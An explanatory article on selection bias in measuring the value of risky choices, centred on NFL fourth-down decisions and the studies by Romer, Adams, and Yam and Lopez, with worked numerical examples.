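# Selection Bias in Estimates of the Value of Risky Decisions

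## How the choice to take a risk distorts its measured value

In the study of risky decisions, selection bias is the error of treating the cases in which people took a risk as a representative sample of all the cases in which they could have taken it. The sample is rarely representative, because people choose which risks to take. Surgeons tend to operate on patients who look strong enough to survive, judges tend to release defendants who look likely to return for trial, and sports coaches gamble when the odds look good. The success rate of the risks people took can therefore be a poor guide to how often the same risk would have succeeded in the cases they passed over.

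The success rate of a risky choice, measured only when people take it, can overstate how well it would work if they took it more often. Suppose coaches seldom try a certain play, and it works two times in three when they do. Perhaps they seldom try it because it seldom has a good chance of working, in which case its success rate would fall if they used it more. The error can also run the other way. If people gamble mostly when they are losing and have run out of better ideas, the gamble's success rate will be lower than it would be for people who were doing fine.

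A decision-maker chooses between a *risky option* and a *safe option*, where the risky option has the wider spread of outcomes. The *attempted cases* are the situations in which someone took the risk, and the *unattempted cases* are those in which someone could have taken it but did not. The *observed success rate* is the share of attempted cases that succeeded, which is the only success rate that records of past decisions contain.

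### The fourth-down decision

Much of the evidence on this problem comes from American football, because its coaches face the same risky choice thousands of times a season and the league records what they did. The team with the ball has four attempts, called *downs*, to move it ten yards towards the opponents' end of the field. Gaining the ten yards earns a *first down*, a new set of four attempts. Getting the ball over the opponents' goal line scores a *touchdown*, worth six points and a chance at a little more. "Fourth and one" means a fourth down with one yard to gain.

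On fourth down, a team can either *go for it* or kick. Going for it means running with the ball or throwing it to try to gain the remaining yards. If that works, the team keeps the ball; if it fails, the opponents take over at that spot. A *punt* is a kick that also gives the ball away, but far down the field, so the opponents start a long way from scoring. A *field goal* is a kick between two upright posts, worth three points and practical only from fairly close range.

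Going for it is usually the risky option and kicking the safe one. Yam and Lopez (2019), in *What was lost?*, a study of thirteen National Football League (NFL) seasons, point out that coaches who go for it also take a personal risk, because they may be blamed for the defeat if the gamble fails but generally escape ridicule if they kick.

### Two possible results, one of them visible

Before a coach makes a fourth-down decision, there are two possible results, one if the team goes for it and one if it kicks. Statisticians call these the *potential outcomes* and write them Y(1) and Y(0). The value of going for it on that play is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can calculate this difference, because the coach's decision lets only one of the two results happen.

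We can observe the result of the choice a team made, but not of the one it rejected. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". It differs from ordinary missing data. Scott Cunningham's textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* contrasts it with losing one's car keys, which still exist somewhere, whereas the result of a punt that nobody kicked will never exist.

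The notation dates from the statistician Jerzy Neyman's work in 1923, but Holland credits Donald Rubin with first applying the ideas to the study of causation. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, concluded that researchers should assign treatments at random whenever they can, and that carefully controlled nonrandomized data are a reasonable and often necessary substitute. Football data are nonrandomized, because no NFL team will make its fourth-down decisions at random.

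Holland gets around the problem by estimating averages over many cases instead of effects in single cases. But the mean of Y(1) over all cases need not equal its mean over the cases in which someone took the risk.

### One hundred fourth downs

An invented example shows how much the choice to take a risk can distort its measured value. Teams face 100 fourth downs. In 50 of them the situation is favourable, and a team that goes for it has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding. In the other 50 it is unfavourable, and the chance is 40 per cent. The coaches can tell the two apart, though not perfectly, and they go for it in 40 of the favourable situations and 10 of the unfavourable ones.

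| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Successes if all went for it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted cases | 40 | 10 | 28 + 4 = 32 | 64% |
| Unattempted cases | 10 | 40 | 7 + 16 = 23 | 46% |
| All cases | 50 | 50 | 35 + 20 = 55 | 55% |

An analyst with the league's records can calculate only the 64 per cent rate, because the other two depend on plays that never took place. The rate over all cases is the average of the attempted and unattempted rates, each weighted by its share of the cases. Here that is 0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 46 = 55 per cent.

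Rearranging the identity shows that the observed rate exceeds the overall rate by the unattempted share times the gap between the two groups, or 0.5 × 18 = 9 percentage points. For a given gap, the bias grows as people take the risk less often. If the coaches had gone for it in only a tenth of the cases and the gap had still been 18 points, the observed rate would have been about 16 points too high. This is a problem because the risks people rarely take are the ones a reformer would like them to take more often.

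Scoring a success as +1, a failure as −1 and the safe option as 0 turns success rates into values. The *break-even rate* is the chance of success at which the risky and safe options have equal expected value. It equals (safe − failure) ÷ (success − failure), which is 50 per cent here. A 64 per cent success rate is worth +0.28 per attempt, 55 per cent is worth +0.10, and 46 per cent is worth −0.08.

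Now suppose the analyst assumes that the +0.28 applies to all 100 situations and recommends going for it every time. The forecast total is 28, but the actual total would be 10. The coaches were already gaining 14 by choosing for themselves (50 attempts at +0.28), so the rule would do worse than their choices by 4. The entire loss comes from the 50 attempts the rule adds, which average −0.08 each.

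The coaches in the example also make mistakes, holding back in ten favourable situations and going for it in ten unfavourable ones. Neither mistake is visible in the 64 per cent figure. Going for it in every favourable situation and no unfavourable one would earn 20.

Favourability here is a *confounder*, a factor that affects both whether the coach takes the risk and how it turns out. If the records include it, the analyst can split the cases as the table does and see that the risk is worth taking in one group but not in the other. The problem is harder when the coach acted on *private information*, something he knew about the chance of success that is missing from the analyst's data, such as a tired defender or a play the opponents have never seen.

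### What the comparison with the safe option adds

Setting the safe option at 0 everywhere kept the arithmetic clean, but it hid a second problem. In practice a kick is also worth more in some situations than in others, and the analyst has to estimate its value from the cases in which teams kicked. The usual procedure is to take the average result where teams went for it and subtract the average result where they did not. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, in the textbook chapter *The Experimental Ideal*, split that difference into two parts:

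E[Y(1) | taken] − E[Y(0) | not taken] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | taken] + { E[Y(0) | taken] − E[Y(0) | not taken] }

E is the average over the cases described after the bar. The left side is the naive comparison. The right side is the real effect of the risk on the attempted cases plus the term in braces, which Angrist and Pischke call selection bias. That term is what the attempted cases would have got from the safe option minus what the unattempted cases did get from it.

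Suppose a kick is worth +0.1 in favourable situations and −0.1 in unfavourable ones. The attempted cases were mostly favourable. They averaged 0.28, but would have averaged 0.06 with a kick. The unattempted cases averaged −0.06. The naive comparison gives a gain of 0.28 − (−0.06) = 0.34. The real gain in the attempted cases is 0.28 − 0.06 = 0.22, and the other 0.12 is bias.

Removing that 0.12 leaves 0.22, which is the average gain in the attempted cases only. The average gain is −0.02 in the unattempted cases and 0.10 over all 100 cases. Cunningham therefore adds a third term to the decomposition, the unattempted share times the difference between the effect on attempted cases and the effect on unattempted ones. This term is 0.5 × (0.22 + 0.02) = 0.12, so the full decomposition is 0.34 = 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.12.

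Cunningham uses "selection bias" only for the middle term, the difference in baselines, and names the last term separately. Both are selection bias in the broader sense, since both come from treating the attempted cases as a fair sample. But an error can come from only one of them. In the simple version of the example, where every kick was worth 0, the baselines matched exactly, so the whole error came from applying a result to cases unlike those that produced it.

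Skill at choosing makes the distortion worse. Cunningham imagines a "Perfect Doctor" who knows how long each of ten patients would live with and without a ventilator, and who gives ventilators to the five who will benefit. Ventilators would add an average of 0.6 years of life across all ten patients. The five who get one gain an average of 4.4 years, and the other five would have lost 3.2. But the ventilated patients live 0.4 years less on average than the others, because if nobody had been ventilated, the gap would have been 4.8 years. The decomposition is −0.4 = 0.6 − 4.8 + 3.8, where 3.8 is half the difference between the two groups' average effects. The comparison has the wrong sign even though the doctor made the best choice for every patient.

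### When the desperate take the risks

Selection can also make a risk look worse than it is, as in the ventilator example, because the people who take it are in trouble. Angrist and Pischke give a real example from a 2005 American health survey, in which people who had spent a night in hospital during the previous year rated their health about 0.7 points worse on a five-point scale than people who had not. The obvious explanation is that sick people go to hospital, though hospitals may also do some harm.

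The bias in the football example can just as easily run the other way. Suppose coaches go for it in 10 favourable situations and 40 unfavourable ones, because most of those who gamble have weak teams that are losing late in the game. They succeed 7 + 16 = 23 times in 50, or 46 per cent of the time. The play seems to lose 0.08 per attempt, so the analyst advises coaches to give it up. But the 50 unattempted cases include 40 favourable ones, and going for it in those 50 cases would have worked 64 per cent of the time and earned +0.28 per case.

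The losing coaches in this version may be choosing sensibly. A team that is behind with little time left gets almost nothing from a punt. If the safe option is worth −0.5 to that team, its break-even rate falls to 25 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance is well worth taking. The analyst's mistake is to apply these teams' success rate to teams that are level, which have a higher break-even rate but also a better chance of success.

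Real fourth downs show both patterns. Yam and Lopez plotted the score at all 37,103 fourth downs in the regular seasons from 2004 to 2016. The margins centred on a tied game among teams that kicked, while the most common margin among teams that went for it was seven points behind. Trailing teams are generally less talented, so Yam and Lopez expected their success rate to understate what better teams would manage. In *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior*, Lopez (2019) found a bias in the other direction. Teams that went for it had slightly less ground to gain than teams that kicked, a difference too small for the official play-by-play records to show. We would need to measure both biases to know which is larger and whether their total is positive or negative.

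Economists had already met the same ambiguity in studying wages, starting with A. D. Roy's 1951 paper on the distribution of earnings, which describes workers who choose between hunting and fishing. The difference between the average earnings of hunters and fishermen does not measure what a fisherman would gain or lose by switching, because each worker has chosen the work where he expects to earn more. The hunters' average therefore leaves out what the fishermen would have earned by hunting. Roy's paper overturned the earlier view, set out in Hotz (2011), *The Roy Model of Self-Selection*, that this difference does measure the gain or loss from switching.

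Hotz then works through a later version of the model, from George Borjas's 1987 paper on migration. Who migrates depends on what people stand to gain by leaving, so the direction of selection depends on how the two countries pay. If skills carry over well from one country to the other, a destination with a wider spread of earnings attracts people who earn above the average at home, and one with a narrower spread attracts people who earn below it. If skills carry over badly, migrants may come from the bottom of the earnings distribution at home and end up near the top in the destination.

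### Which cases a question is about

Whether a biased average matters depends on what the analyst wants to know, and analysts can easily switch questions without noticing.

The observed success rate is the right one for judging whether past risks were worth taking, because that question concerns only the attempted cases. In the original example, the coaches' success rate of 64 per cent beats the break-even rate of 50, so their gambles were worth taking as a group. The break-even rate must also be the one that applied to those cases, or a difference in baselines can distort the comparison.

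If the question is whether coaches should go for it every time, the relevant rate is the 46 per cent for the unattempted cases, because the new rule would change only those decisions. Lopez makes the same distinction about the argument that teams should pass more and run less. It is much harder to show that the teams that ran would have done better by passing, which is a causal claim, than to show that passes produce better results than runs. For the same reason, Yam and Lopez set out to estimate the gain that kicking teams would have made by going for it.

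More often, the proposal is that decision-makers should be a little bolder. Its value depends on the *marginal cases*, those that would then switch from safe to risky, and none of the three rates in the table describes them. Ten more attempts by the coaches would raise the total by 4 if they came in the ten favourable situations the coaches had been passing up, but would lower it by 2 if they came in unfavourable ones.

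Suppose a coach judges the chance of success on every fourth down perfectly, the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and the coach goes for it whenever the chance is above the break-even rate of 50 per cent. The attempts will succeed 75 per cent of the time, yet the coach should not attempt more, because even the best remaining case has a chance of just under 50 per cent. The unattempted cases as a whole would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Similarly, in Roy's model the marginal worker, as Hotz puts it, is indifferent between the two occupations, however well the average hunter does out of hunting. Good judgement produces a high success rate among the risks people take, so a high rate alone is not evidence that they are too cautious.

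### Why a larger sample does not help

With only 50 attempts, luck alone makes the 64 per cent uncertain by roughly 7 percentage points either way. If every count were a thousand times larger, so that the coaches went for it 50,000 times, the uncertainty would shrink to about 0.2 points. The estimate would stay near 64 per cent, even though the rate would still be 55 over all cases and 46 in the unattempted ones. More data reduce the error from luck but not the bias from the coaches' choices about when to go for it.

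The health survey had nearly 98,000 respondents, and the gap between people who had been in hospital and people who had not was almost 59 times its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. The two groups almost certainly differ, but the gap is almost no evidence of how hospital care affects health.

Cunningham simulates 100,000 patients for whom a ventilator adds 0.59 years of life on average. When the Perfect Doctor decides who gets one, simply comparing ventilated patients with the others gives an estimate of 0.24 years, and the large sample does not correct the error. When a "Bad Doctor" instead ventilates the first 50,000 of the same patients and sends the rest home, regardless of who might benefit, the same comparison gives 0.56 years, close to the true average.

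Most data on real decisions come from people who, like the Perfect Doctor, try to choose the better option in each case, so analysts have to correct for the bias this creates. They can use *matching*, which pairs each unattempted case with an attempted one that looks similar in the records. This works only if the records contain everything that matters. They can use a *selection model*, which links an equation for who takes the risk to an equation for who succeeds. They can also use an *instrument*, something close to random that pushed some people towards the risk and others away from it, and that affected the outcome only through that choice.

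## Romer's fourth-down study and its third-down substitute

An analyst who distrusts the attempted cases can instead measure the success rate on plays where the coach did not face the same choice. David Romer, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, did this for fourth downs. According to The New York Times' *Strategies on Fourth Down, From a Mathematical Point of View* (2002), the project began when Romer heard radio commentators say that a team two yards from a touchdown should obviously take the easy three points of a field goal, which was not obvious to him. He circulated a working paper, *It's Fourth Down and What Does the Bellman Equation Say?* (2002), and published the final version as *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006).

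The second title reflects Romer's real interest. Economists usually assume that firms maximise profits, because firms that do not should lose out to firms that do. The assumption is hard to test in a large company, where decisions are complicated and data scarce. In football the decision is simple, the records are nearly complete, and competition for the coaches' jobs is strong. Head coaches earned about $3 million a year, and more than a fifth of their jobs changed hands annually. If even these coaches regularly made the worse choice, there would be more reason to doubt the assumption for other firms too.

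### Valuing a position on the field

Football analysts measure the value of a situation in two ways. *Win probability* is a team's chance of winning from that situation. *Expected points* is usually the average net value of the next score. Romer used a longer-run version, the average difference between the points that the team with the ball and its opponent will go on to score, assuming the two teams are equally good.

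The value of having the ball at one spot depends on the value of the spots that follow, which depend in turn on the spots after them. Dynamic programming is a method for solving chains like this. Its central relation, the Bellman equation, takes this form here:

V(now) = average of [P + B × V(next)]

P is the net points the team scores before the next situation. B is +1 if the same team then has the ball and −1 if the opponents have it. Every V appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation doesn't give the values directly. An analyst can find them by setting every V to zero, computing the average on the right from the recorded plays, substituting the results for the old values, and repeating until the values stop changing. Romer used a regression that gives the same values, then smoothed them across field positions.

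Romer used 11,112 first-quarter situations from 732 games in the 1998, 1999 and 2000 seasons. He chose the first quarter because points are not all worth the same late in a game. A team two points behind with seconds left would much rather have a certain three points than a three-in-seven chance of seven, though both average three points.

Yard lines are numbered from the nearer goal line, so a team "on its own 15" is 15 yards from the line it defends and 85 from the one it attacks. A first down there is worth about zero points. On a team's own 1 it is worth −1.6 points, because the opponents are better placed to score. Beyond the 15 the value rises by about a point for every 18 yards. A touchdown has a net value of 6.4 points and a field goal 2.4, a little less than the points scored, because the scoring team must then kick the ball to its opponents.

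These values have their own selection problem, because good teams are near their opponents' goal line more often than bad teams. Romer re-estimated them without the third of games in which bookmakers favoured one team by seven points or more. Outside the first two yards of the field, no value changed by more than 0.08 points, and the changes did not follow the pattern that selection would produce.

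### How often coaches should go for it

These values give the break-even rate for a fourth down. For a team two yards from a touchdown, a field goal is nearly certain and worth 2.4, while a touchdown is worth 6.4. If the attempt fails, the opponents start two yards from their own goal line, which is worth about −1.5 to them and so about +1.5 to the team that failed. The break-even rate is therefore (2.4 − 1.5) ÷ (6.4 − 1.5), or about 18 per cent. Teams there score a touchdown about 45 per cent of the time. Romer estimated that trying for it adds about 3 percentage points to a team's chance of winning, a large gain for one play. Teams in his sample faced this decision nine times and kicked every time.

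Romer repeated the comparison over the whole field, estimating the value of kicking from 2,560 first-quarter kicks. In its own half, a team should go for it with less than about 4 yards to gain. The limit rises to 9.8 yards on the opponents' 33, where a field goal is unlikely to succeed and a punt gains little ground. It falls to 4 yards on the 21. Within 5 yards of the goal line, a team should always go for it.

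Coaches usually kicked even when the estimates favoured going for it. They went for it on 109 of the 1,068 fourth downs where the estimates favoured doing so, and on 9 of the 1,604 where the estimates favoured kicking. Romer estimated that better fourth-down decisions would raise a team's win probability by about 2.1 percentage points per game, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons. The gain is modest because few plays in a game are affected.

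### Third downs in place of fourth downs

All of this depends on the chance of success, and the sample contained only 118 actual fourth-down attempts in the first quarter. Romer did not rely on them because they were too few to estimate a success rate for each distance and position, and because they were probably unusual. A team may go for it when it knows it is particularly likely to succeed, or when it is desperate.

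Romer therefore used 4,733 third-down plays and calculated what each would have been worth on fourth down. Plays that gained the first down kept their value, while those that fell short counted as failed attempts that gave the opponents the ball on the spot. Teams needing one yard succeeded 64 per cent of the time, teams needing five yards 44 per cent, and teams needing ten yards 34 per cent.

Almost every team that reaches third down runs an ordinary play, so a coach's appetite for risk does not determine which third downs enter the data. But the analyst has to assume that a third-down play goes much as a fourth-down play would.

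A long gain is worth more, relative to just making the first down, on third down than on fourth. Take a team on its own 30 that needs two yards. On third down, gaining 15 yards instead of none is worth 1.4 times as much as gaining just the two. On fourth down it is worth 1.2 times as much, because avoiding failure matters more. The offence should therefore accept a lower chance of a long gain to make the first down more likely, and the defence should accept a higher chance of a long gain to make the first down less likely. Whether the success rate rises or falls depends on which side has more control over the play. Romer saw no reason to think the defence had much more control than the offence, and the difference between 1.4 and 1.2 is small.

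He also checked the third-down predictions against real fourth downs. To get enough of them, he used 1,338 attempts from the whole game except the last two minutes of each half. Their average value differed from the prediction by 0.006 points. When he adjusted for the score and for which team was the favourite, the difference became −0.042 points, equivalent to a success rate one percentage point lower. The 2005 revision of the paper gives the first difference a standard error of 0.7 points, which is twice the average gain from going for it and would make the check nearly worthless. It may be a misprint for 0.07, since there were more than a thousand plays and their values vary by perhaps two or three points.

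Even an exact match between third-down and fourth-down success rates would cover only the fourth downs when teams went for it. Teams might be 5 percentage points less likely to convert a typical fourth down than a third down, while coaches go for it only when their chances are 5 points better than usual. The two rates would then match, but third downs would still overstate the chances of success on the fourth downs when coaches didn't go for it.

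Romer answered that private information would have to be enormous to justify the kicks. On fourth and one between the opponents' 40 and 35, teams kick about half the time. The break-even success rate for going for it is 39 per cent, and the third-down success rate is 64 per cent. If the kicks were right, teams must have had an average chance below 39 per cent in the situations where they kicked. They must then have succeeded more than 89 per cent of the time when they went for it to bring the overall average up to 64. Actual attempts succeed far less often than that.

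The argument is stronger in a team's own half, where teams went for it on only 7 of the 512 fourth downs on which Romer's estimates favoured doing so. Even if all seven had been certain to succeed, removing them would lower the average chance of success by less than a percentage point. Private information could justify some of the kicks, but not most of them, unless the third-down success rate was wrong for fourth downs as a whole.

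### Adams returns to the fourth downs

Christopher Adams, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, questioned that rate. In *Estimating the Value of "Going For It" (When No One Does)* (2006), he used Romer's data to estimate fourth-down success in four ways, none of which simply applied the third-down rate.

Adams began with the 544 real attempts from the first three quarters, when fewer teams are desperate, and fitted a smooth curve relating success to the yards needed. The third-down curve lay within the margin of error at every distance. The point estimates were slightly higher for fourth downs than for third downs at short distances and slightly lower beyond 2.6 yards. But the great majority of these attempts needed a yard or less, so the estimate at four yards depends mostly on the shape he chose for the curve. The records also put every distance under a yard and a half in one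 group. Adams suspected that needing a few inches was very different from needing a full yard, and Lopez's later work with exact distances confirmed this.

To get more attempts at longer distances, he had to include the fourth quarter, when many of the teams that go for it are losing, so he needed a selection model.

### How the selection model works

The economist James Heckman developed this method in the 1970s. The version for yes-or-no outcomes, which Stata's *heckprobit* manual sets out, has two equations:

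- Choice: the team goes for it if (recorded factors affecting the choice) + u > 0.
- Success: the attempt works if (recorded factors affecting success) + v > 0. The analyst sees this result only when the team went for it.

The terms u and v stand for everything the records leave out. The model assumes each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between them, ρ (rho), measures the selection. If coaches go for it because of hidden advantages, such as an injured defender, a high u tends to come with a high v, and ρ is positive. If they go for it because they are desperate in ways the records miss, and desperate teams are weak, ρ is negative. If ρ is zero, the attempted cases are a fair sample once the analyst adjusts for the recorded factors.

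The less the recorded factors favour going for it, the larger u must have been for a team that did, and the more v should differ from its average. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and a certain kind of play has a true success rate of 50 per cent. Teams that go for it will succeed about 60 per cent of the time in situations where half of all teams would try, and about 76 per cent of the time where only 3 per cent would. The model estimates ρ by comparing the success of likely and unlikely attempts, then uses it to estimate how the unattempted cases would have gone.

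The comparison is clean only if something makes attempts more or less likely without affecting their success. Suppose some coaches were bold by temperament, regardless of how good their teams were. A bold coach would make attempts in many ordinary situations, and a timid coach only in the most promising ones. If the timid coach's attempts succeeded more often at the same distance, the difference would measure the selection.

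Without such a variable, the same factors appear in both equations. The correction for selection is then just another curved function of, say, distance, and the analyst can separate it from the direct effect of distance on success only by assuming that u and v are exactly normal and that the recorded factors enter in exactly the chosen form. The Stata manual describes such a model as "identified only by functional form". If the true curve relating distance to success has a slightly different shape, the analyst will mistake the difference for selection.

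Freedman and Sekhon (2010), in *Endogeneity in Probit Response Models*, showed that the method can go wrong even when its assumptions hold. They simulated 500 samples of 1,000 cases each from a model of this type, with a true coefficient of 0.75. Ignoring selection gave an average estimate of 0.73. A popular two-step shortcut gave 0.82, more than tripling the error. Fitting both equations together gave 0.75, but when they weakened the influence of the recorded factors, standard software often stopped before finding the best fit.

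Adams fitted his model to 11,358 fourth downs, of which 1,332 were attempts. His choice equation included distance, field position, the score, the time left, the bookmakers' point spread and the identities of both teams. His success equation included only distance and its square. The adjusted success rates were almost always below the third-down rates, but by no more than about two percentage points. The estimate of ρ was −0.04, with a standard error of 0.06.

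That is only weak evidence for Romer. The model assumes that many variables affect only the choice, including the strength of the offence and of the opposing defence, but both of these also affect whether an attempt succeeds. Adams himself warned that the adjustment came from assumptions about distributions and functional form. The estimate of ρ is also less precise than it looks. Two standard errors either way gives a range from −0.16 to +0.08. On a play that only 3 per cent of teams would try, with a true success rate of 50 per cent, those two values would produce observed success rates of about 36 and 57 per cent. Daly-Grafstein, in *Correcting for preferential bias in NFL fourth-down decision making*, later fitted a more general selection model to the 2014 to 2021 seasons and found a positive correlation.

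### A video game and a defence that adapts

Adams's third method avoided relying on coaches' decisions by simulating 535 fourth-down attempts in *Madden NFL 07*, a football video game that uses ratings of real players. He varied the teams, field position and distance himself, and had to call the plays by hand because the computer's coaches, like real ones, rarely went for it. On short-yardage plays where he had the defence crowd the line of scrimmage, where the play begins, success rates were up to 8 percentage points below the third-down rates, though the difference was not statistically significant.

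Nobody chose which cases to attempt here, so this kind of selection bias disappears, but it is still unclear whether the game resembles football. Adams called the game a black box because he did not know what data its designers had used. He had also improved the defence by hand without looking for the offence's best response, which might be a quick pass over the crowded line.

The fourth method gave the result that Adams thought most damaging to Romer. It treats each play as a contest in which the offence chooses to run or pass and the defence prepares for one or the other. The offence does better when the defence guesses wrong, so in equilibrium each side mixes its plays unpredictably, in proportions that leave the other nothing to gain by switching. Adams estimated the chances of success from third-down data, where a team that fails can still punt. He then changed the consequence of failure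 to that of fourth down, where the team gives up the ball where it is, and solved for the new equilibrium.

Fourth-down success rates fell sharply in a team's own half. With one yard to go, his example team, the Philadelphia Eagles, would succeed between 21 and 31 per cent of the time on its own 25 and never inside its own 20. At rates like these, coaches are right to kick in their own half, although they should still go for it more often than they do around midfield and near the opponents' goal line.

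The mechanism in the model can't easily explain such a large fall. On third down with a yard to go on a team's own 25, Romer's values make a successful 15-yard pass worth about 2.6 points more than a failure, and a successful short run about 1.8 more. On fourth down the differences are about 4.7 and 3.9. The ratio of the pass's value to the run's drops from about 1.4 to 1.2, as it does in Romer's own example. Putting these values into Adams's equations, with a third-down success rate of 64 per cent and an ordinary mix of runs and passes, changes the success rate by only one or two percentage points. A simulation with invented numbers in Adams's later textbook chapter, *Estimating Games*, produces a similar drop, from 38.7 to 36.9 per cent.

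Most of the reported fall must therefore come from another part of the estimation. Adams wrote that it was hard to tell what was driving the results. His equations also gave slightly negative success rates on a team's own 15-yard line, and he reset these to zero. The textbook chapter estimates the game by a different method and still concludes that coaches punt about as often as they should. Both versions assume that teams mix runs and passes as the theory recommends. *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (Kovash and Levitt, 2009) disputes this for the NFL.

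Adams's general point holds despite the problem with his numbers. A third-down rate comes from plays in which both sides respond to third-down incentives, so no amount of third-down data can show how defences would respond to a team that always went for it on fourth down. Aaron Schatz, who edited the website Football Outsiders, told Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction* that frequent fourth-down attempts would transform the way opponents defended.

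### Why coaches kick

If Romer's success rates are roughly right, coaches kick when going for it would win more games. Coaches may want to win but misjudge the odds, because they rely on experience and failed gambles are easy to remember. Another explanation is that coaches have private information, which can explain some individual kicks but not the overall pattern on Romer's figures.

The third explanation is risk aversion. Caution about points explains little, because Romer estimated that seven early points add 2.4 times as much to the chance of winning as three do, slightly more than the ratio of the points themselves. A coach who cares only about winning should also take whichever option gives the higher chance of it, however much he hates to lose. To choose the other option, he would have to dislike swings in that chance during the game. On fourth and one between the opponents' 40 and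 35, a punt leaves a team with about a 51 per cent chance of winning. Going for it leads to 57 per cent if it works and 47 if it fails, an average of about 53. To be indifferent between the two, a coach must give a fall in the chance of winning roughly three times the weight of an equal rise.

That weight might come from the blame for failed gambles that Yam and Lopez described. Michael Lewis, the author of *Moneyball*, argued in ESPN's *If I Only Had The Nerve* that even success has a downside, because a coach who goes for it more than anyone else insults the colleagues who kick. In December 2007 Brian Billick, the coach of the Baltimore Ravens, kicked a late field goal to tie a game against a team that had lost all thirteen of its games, and then lost in overtime. He said he could imagine the criticism if he had gone for the touchdown and failed. The Ravens fired him later that month.

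Romer suggested that better data and analysis should gradually make coaches bolder if their caution was a mistake, but would change nothing if they simply disliked the risk. *Learning risk preferences in Markov decision processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that coaches' apparent tolerance for risk rose between 2014 and 2022. That fits the mistake explanation better, though a change in how owners and commentators judge a failed gamble would have had the same effect.

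Sandholtz and colleagues assumed that coaches' decisions were the best available and asked what the coaches must have wanted, whereas researchers usually assume what coaches want and ask whether their decisions achieve it. In the Sandholtz model, a coach ranks options by a chosen *quantile* of their possible results instead of by their average. The 30 per cent quantile is the result that an option falls short of about 30 per cent of the time, so a coach who uses low quantiles gives most weight to bad results. Sandholtz and colleagues looked for the quantile that reproduced the most real decisions.

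Coaches generally behaved as if they were looking at low quantiles. They took more risk in the opponents' half than in their own. When their chance of winning was below 5 per cent, they were about as bold there as a model that maximised win probability.

The inferred quantile depends on the success rate the researchers assume. Suppose an attempt has a 64 per cent chance of success, and a punt is worth more than a failed attempt but less than a successful one. The lowest 36 per cent of results from going for it are all failures, so a coach who judges each option by a quantile below 36 will punt, and one who uses a higher quantile will go for it. An analyst who sees a punt therefore concludes that the coach's quantile is below 36. But if this team's real chance of success was 45 per cent, the dividing line was 55, and a coach who judged by the median result would also have punted.

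Sandholtz and colleagues used league-average success rates for each distance and ten-yard zone of the field. They thought selection bias distorted the data on fourth-down attempts, so they added third-down plays, as Romer had done. Any error from using third-down plays therefore appears in their results as a preference for caution or risk.

One result suggests that this happened. The researchers ran the same procedure on the recommendations of a computer model that are based only on win probability and should therefore show the same tolerance of risk everywhere on the field. The model appeared more tolerant of risk in the opponents' half than in a team's own half. The researchers thought that selection bias in the data behind the recommendations might be part of the reason, since better teams face more of their fourth downs in the opponents' half. They did not estimate separate success rates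 for each team because there were too few plays, so a coach who kicks because his offence is weak appears in their results as a coach who dislikes risk.

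## Fourth and one: what the exact distance revealed

Romer estimated fourth-down success from third downs because he distrusted the data from actual fourth-down attempts. Yam and Lopez used those attempts, but tried to match each team that kicked with one in nearly the same position that had gone for it. They wanted to estimate how much, on average, the kicking teams would have gained by going for it.

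### Pairing each kick with an attempt

They first used The New York Times's "4th Down Bot" to decide which kicks were questionable. The Bot recommended going for it, punting or trying a field goal, based on field position and the yards needed. In the regular seasons from 2004 to 2016, teams kicked on 9,348 (71 per cent) of the 13,172 fourth downs on which the Bot's chart favoured going for it.

Yam and Lopez had 17 recorded variables for each play, including field position, yards to go, the score, the time, the bookmakers' point spread, the weather and ratings of both teams' running and passing. Hardly any two plays match on all 17, so they condensed the variables into a *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a team in that situation would go for it.

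One score can stand in for 17 variables because attempts and kicks with the same score have the same mix of those variables, on average. Among plays with a score of 30 per cent, some involve a strong offence that needs one yard in its own half, and others a weak offence that needs three yards while trailing. Three in ten teams of each kind go for it, so the two kinds appear in the same proportions among the attempts as among the kicks. As *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* explains, Rosenbaum and Rubin showed that this holds for any set of measured variables if the score is the true probability of going for it.

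Yam and Lopez dropped the plays whose propensity scores had no counterpart in the other group, which left 8,812 kicks and 3,438 attempts. They then paired each kick with the most similar attempt that had the same recorded yards to go, fell within 7.5 minutes of it on the game clock, and differed by no more than half a standard deviation in propensity score and in win probability. This produced 7,698 pairs and left 1,114 kicks unmatched. Because attempts were scarce, the same attempt could be used in several pairs, and on average each was used in more than two.

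In one pair, the Atlanta Falcons had a fourth and two on the Green Bay 35 in 2013, five minutes into a tied game. They punted, and their chance of winning fell by 2.4 percentage points. They were matched with New England in 2005, which had a fourth and two on the New Orleans 32, ten minutes into a tied game. New England completed a four-yard pass, and its chance of winning rose by 8.5 percentage points. The pair therefore gives an estimate of 10.9 percentage points for what Atlanta lost by punting. The pass could easily have failed, so only the average over many pairs is informative.

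Matching balanced the attempts and kicks on the recorded variables. Before matching, seven of these variables differed between the two groups by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for imbalance, and afterwards none did.

After the play, teams that went for it had a win probability 1.9 percentage points higher, on average, than their partners who kicked. This added up to about 4.7 wins per team over the 13 seasons, or roughly 0.4 a year, close to Romer's estimate. The total ranged from 1.5 wins for New Orleans to 6.7 for Cleveland. These figures assume that only one team changes its habits. If its rivals did the same, they would take back some of the gain.

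The paper's breakdown of the gain by yards to go doesn't fit its main result. The largest gain in the breakdown is 0.7 points, on fourth and two, but the main result is an average gain of 1.9, and an average cannot exceed its largest component. The breakdown must use a different measure or contain a mistake.

### An assumption the data cannot test

The estimate depends on an assumption called *ignorability*. It holds that among plays with the same recorded variables, the coach's choice is unrelated to how either option would have turned out. In symbols, with W for the choice and X for the recorded variables:

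Pr(W | X, Y(0), Y(1)) = Pr(W | X)

In plainer terms, no unrecorded factor affects both the choice and the result. Yam and Lopez said that this assumption is not testable.

Suppose that in 100 pairs the attempts succeeded 60 times. If the teams that kicked had gone for it, they might also have succeeded 60 times, or only 45. The records would be the same either way, because those teams never made the attempts.

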